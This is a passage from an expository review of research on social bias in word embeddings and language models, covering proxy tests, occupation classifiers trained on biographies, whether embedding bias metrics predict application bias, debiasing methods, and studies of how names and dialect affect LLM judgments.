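"Hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" by 0.12. For "cab driver" the same difference is −0.07. The formula subtracts the second difference from the first, which gives 0.19, so the condition holds.

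The condition is easier to meet than the example suggests. If the cosines for "cab driver" were 0.10 and 0.09, the result would still be 0.11, even though both jobs would be closer to "volleyball". A result of 0.001 would also meet the condition.

Swinger and colleagues checked this condition for every combination in which all four sets of words were significant. It held for 99% of 2,713 combinations in Google News, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe. Unrelated words would meet it about half the time.

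These percentages are less surprising given that UBE had picked all the words for their closeness to the same names. Suppose the difference between the two sets of job words has a cosine of 0.35 with the difference between the two groups' names, the same is true of the sports words, and everything else about them is random. In 300 dimensions, about 99% of such combinations would meet the condition. The result does confirm that the jobs and sports are still linked when the test doesn't use the names, which is the point Swinger and colleagues wanted to make.

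The test shows potential harm rather than actual harm, for two reasons. First, some of the links come from what the words mean. Swinger and colleagues give the example that "volunteer" is closer to "volunteers" than to "recruits", which any software could reasonably use. They leave the exact definition of a proxy open, so nobody knows how many of the combinations are proxies. Second, the test involves no application, employer or decision. A real system usually learns from examples of its task, and this training can strengthen a link in the embedding or make it irrelevant.

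### Predicting occupations from biographies

Two of UBE's designers also worked on *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which studied a system closer to real recruitment. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

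The measure of bias is the difference between the percentage of women and the percentage of men in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons, so out of 1,000 surgeons it would identify about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons it identified, 11.6% of those contacted would be women.

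De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" and retrained the classifiers. The table shows the correlation between the gap in each occupation and its share of women. A high correlation means that the classifier does worse with whichever sex is already in the minority in an occupation. For the last column, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the original classifiers separately, after removing first names and swapping the other gendered words.

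| Classifier | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without them | Predictions that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of words present, no embedding | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network using fastText vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

Deleting the names and pronouns reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but some gaps remained large. Other words still revealed the person's sex. On biographies balanced by sex and occupation, a classifier guessed it correctly from the remaining text 68% of the time. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

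The classifier in the first row used no embedding, yet its gaps followed the share of women about as closely as the others' did. Most of the problem therefore seems to come from the biographies used for training, and replacing the embedding with a perfectly neutral one might not have solved it.

Still, an embedding can undo part of the effect of deleting words from the training data. When De-Arteaga and colleagues put "she" back into the biographies for testing, the neural network trained without pronouns gave the word more weight than the network trained with them did. They attribute this to the embedding, which places "she" near words that the network had learned to use.

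De-Arteaga and colleagues tested only the effects of gender and describe measuring the effects of race as important future work. Researchers have continued to use the biographies. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), for example, uses them to measure gender gaps in a fine-tuned language model.

### Does a biased embedding predict a biased system?

Engineers could skip the harder test of a finished system if a WEAT on its embedding predicted how the system would behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings, some with weaker associations than the original and some with stronger ones. They then built systems with each version and compared the systems' bias with the WEAT scores.

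Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether bias in word embeddings correlates with bias in the systems that use them. They studied coreference resolution (working out whom a word like "he" refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. For coreference, they found a moderate correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For hate speech, no correlation held across conditions, and some were negative. They concluded that engineers should test applications directly.

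The Spanish experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues included the only test involving migrants. It compared names associated with migrants and non-migrants, but the names came from research on which names sound upper or lower class. The researchers used class as a stand-in for migrant status because the two are closely related. They also note that names are rare on Twitter, where people usually go by handles. The lack of a clear correlation is therefore weak evidence about ethnic associations.

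There was a more general problem with the comparison. The WEATs concerned subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test concerned occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with words taken from each application's own data. They used 45 embeddings and added a test of race, which compared how well a hate-speech detector worked on tweets that sounded white and tweets that sounded African American. These are the ranges of the correlations between WEAT scores and bias in the systems:

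| Application | With standard WEAT words | With words from the application's data |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matching words, the WEAT predicted bias in coreference very well. It still failed to predict bias for hate speech, and none of the correlations for race were significant. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that results for a language model also depend on the data. A measure of gender bias inside the model correlated strongly with bias in its applications, but the $r^2$ fell to 0.025 when the two measurements used different datasets.

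The difference probably arises because coreference resolution resembles a WEAT more closely than hate-speech detection does. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a coreference system has to match "he" to one of the two occupations, which is almost the same comparison as a WEAT between occupations and pronouns. A hate-speech detector has to classify a whole tweet, and Katô and Miyao point out that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

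The high correlations come from embeddings that Katô and Miyao had deliberately altered using expanded versions of the same word lists, so the result mainly shows that moving "secretary" closer to "she" changes both scores. Despite these correlations, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could still produce a coreference system with a clear gender gap.

An association between "cornerback" and "cab driver" would probably matter most in software that directly compares the words in a job application with job titles. It would probably matter less in a system that learns from thousands of past hiring decisions, because any bias in those decisions could easily have a larger effect.

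### Removing race and religion from the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a single direction from the embeddings, which suits a contrast between two groups. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to several groups at once. The paper's analogies were unreliable, but the removal method does not depend on them.

The method starts with sets of words that differ mainly in the group they refer to. A set for religion might contain "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". It subtracts the average of each set from the words in it, then finds the $k$ main directions in which the remaining vectors vary, $\vec b_1,\ldots,\vec b_k$. For words that ought to be neutral, it removes everything that lies along those directions and restores the vector's length to 1:

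$$\vec w\,'=\frac{\vec w-\vec w_B}{\|\vec w-\vec w_B\|},\qquad \vec w_B=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\vec w\cdot\vec b_i)\,\vec b_i$$

Suppose the first two entries of every vector contain the differences between religions, and the vector for "violent" is (0.36, 0.48, 0.80). Removing the religious part leaves (0, 0, 0.80), which becomes (0, 0, 1) after rescaling. A final step adjusts the group words in each set so that every neutral word is equally close to all of them. Manzini and colleagues call this procedure "hard" debiasing. Their "soft" version applies a single transformation to the whole embedding, chosen to shrink the group differences while changing the similarities between words as little as possible.

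They tried both on a word2vec embedding of posts by Americans on Reddit. Their score is the average distance between group words and stereotyped attributes. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average cosine:

| | Before | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| Religion | 0.141 | 0.066 | 0.106 |
| Gender | 0.377 | 0.300 | 0.253 |

All the averages fell, but an average over every group can fall without the groups becoming more equal. For example, if "mosque" has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with "violent" and "church" has a similarity of 0.00, the average is 0.10. Lowering them to 0.15 and −0.05 halves the average, but the gap between the two religions is still 0.20.

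Manzini and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings still worked, after stereotyped associations were removed, for tasks such as recognising names and parts of speech. Performance changed only slightly. These tests did not measure whether systems built on the embeddings treated people more fairly.

### What removal leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg, whose clustering test showed that debiased words still group by gender, also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others from their debiased vectors. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. With a version of GloVe designed to keep gender in a separate part of each vector, it was right 96.5% of the time even with that part removed.

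They argue that discrimination is more likely to come from links among such words than from a link between a job and the word "she". A program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to prefer some words typical of men's résumés and then extend the preference to similar words. Removing the gender direction would not prevent this. Swinger and colleagues make the same argument about sports, and the biographies provide some support for it.

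However, some of the gender information the classifier recovered is part of what the words mean. The most female words in the embedding included "breastfeeding" and "bra". An embedding could not hide their connection with women without losing much of their meaning, so hiding all gender information is not a sensible goal. The test also does not show how often a hiring system would use the information that remains.

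Gonen and Goldberg tested only gender, but Manzini and colleagues ran a similar check on their own method and found that words with similar biases still clustered together. Removing more directions weakened the clusters but presumably also removed more of the words' meaning. A link such as the one between Rohan and "rupees" would probably be especially hard to remove, because information about countries is spread over so much of the vocabulary.

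A newer approach can apply the same procedure to any group without having to define each one. It uses the stereotype content model, a theory from psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence. Researchers calculate a direction for each from opposites such as "genuine" and "fake" or "able" and "unable", then remove both directions. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) extended this to combinations of race and gender. The study made more than 1,600 combined identities by adding or joining the vectors of a race word and a gender word, then applied three removal methods in three embeddings.

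They report that the method works well for combined identities and largely preserves meaning. Their main score compares, before and after removal, how the identities rank by closeness to words about warmth and competence. The score was at least 0.997 in every combined case, where 1 means the ranking did not change.

This result is weak evidence that the method reduced bias, because if one group was closer to "friendly" than another before, it almost always still was afterwards. The gaps might have shrunk, but the score doesn't measure that. The other score, the share of analogies completed correctly, was between 2% and 14% for the combined identities. Kocadag and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any application, so their results show that the embeddings changed little but not whether any system became fairer. Removing warmth and competence would also have no obvious effect on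 associations with tortillas or cricket, which involve neither.

### Static vectors inside language models

Large language models now do much of the work that engineers once did with static embeddings, but Kocadag and colleagues note that static embeddings remain in use for many language tasks because they need less computing power. Language models also contain static embeddings. A transformer, the design behind these models, first looks up a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, and later layers adjust that vector to fit the sentence.

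Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, examined this first table in RoBERTa, an openly available relative of BERT. The table has 50,265 entries, each made up of 768 numbers. They sorted the entries into 200 clusters with K-means, the method UBE uses, and found at least 67 with a clear theme. One contained occupations such as "journalist" and "lawyer", and others contained foods, sports, clothing and first names. A cluster of surnames had Gonzalez, Lopez, Rodriguez, Hernandez and Cohen nearest its centre. Another cluster combined "Muslim" with "Pakistan", "Syria" and "Pakistani".

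The input table therefore has some of the structure that UBE relies on, including a link between a religion and particular countries. Grindrod and Grindrod did not measure which names lie near which jobs or foods. UBE would need changes to measure this, because models of this kind split many rare words into pieces, so a name like Yareli might have no vector of its own.

Even if the input vectors contain the same associations, later layers can override them. There is some evidence that the input vectors matter, at least for gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues (2020), who found that the embedding layer affected gender bias in generated text more than any other layer did. But the only way to find out what a current model does with a name is to test its answers.

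### Names in current models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. Researchers and companies increasingly use models to label text in this way. Each text appeared once with a white name and once with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic one. The texts contained almost nothing relevant to the questions. Apart from the name, one read, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine."

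The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority names minus the share for the white names:

| Question | Names | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent? | Asian | +0.043 | 17 of 19 |
| Poor? | Hispanic | +0.022 | 18 of 19 |
| Background in science or technology? | Hispanic | −0.027 | 18 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined? | Black | −0.060 | 18 of 19 |
| Aggressive? | Black | +0.012 | 18 of 19 |
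| Hireable? | Black | +0.031 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | Arab | +0.076 | 19 of 19 |

Name-based associations persist, and several match familiar stereotypes, but they are small. A gap of 0.022 means 22 more "yes" answers per 1,000 pairs of texts, and only 116 of 2,964 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing.

The agreement among the models is impressive, but it is not independent evidence, because they were all given the same names and texts. Törnberg chose the names by their cosine similarity, in a text embedding, to phrases such as "African American person". This method favours unusually distinctive names and lets in some odd ones, such as Arlene, Alain and Rajesh in the Arab list.

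The hireability results are the opposite of the usual pattern of discrimination, found for example in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected when training models not to penalise minority names in hiring, a bias auditors often check for. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after such training.

Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg wrote texts with the same content in standard English and African American English. Every model rated the African American English version as less professional in tone, with an average gap of −0.774. Some of this gap may reflect conventional ideas of professional style, but the gaps of −0.305 for being hireable and −0.179 for being intelligent are harder to defend. Llama 4 Maverick linked 22% of the African American English texts with prison, and none of the standard English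 ones. Deleting names would not prevent this, because the dialect itself acts as a proxy for race.

Abdullah X (2026) tested whether models with stronger associations also make more biased decisions, in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. The study gave eight models Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. When the models had to divide 100 points among levels of social status, they gave the elite names 6 to 62 more high-status points than the common ones, a significant difference in seven of the eight models.

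The models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The candidates had the same qualifications but different surnames. In five models, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a large advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, which is not significant. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, though a comparison of 80 pairs of surnames within the models gave a correlation of only 0.065.

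The amount of information besides the name probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Abdullah X's candidates had detailed qualifications, whereas Törnberg's texts gave the models little information besides the name. If so, names should matter more in applications that contain less other information. Neither study replaced the name with a sport or a food, so the link between "cornerback" and "cab driver" remains untested in language models as well.
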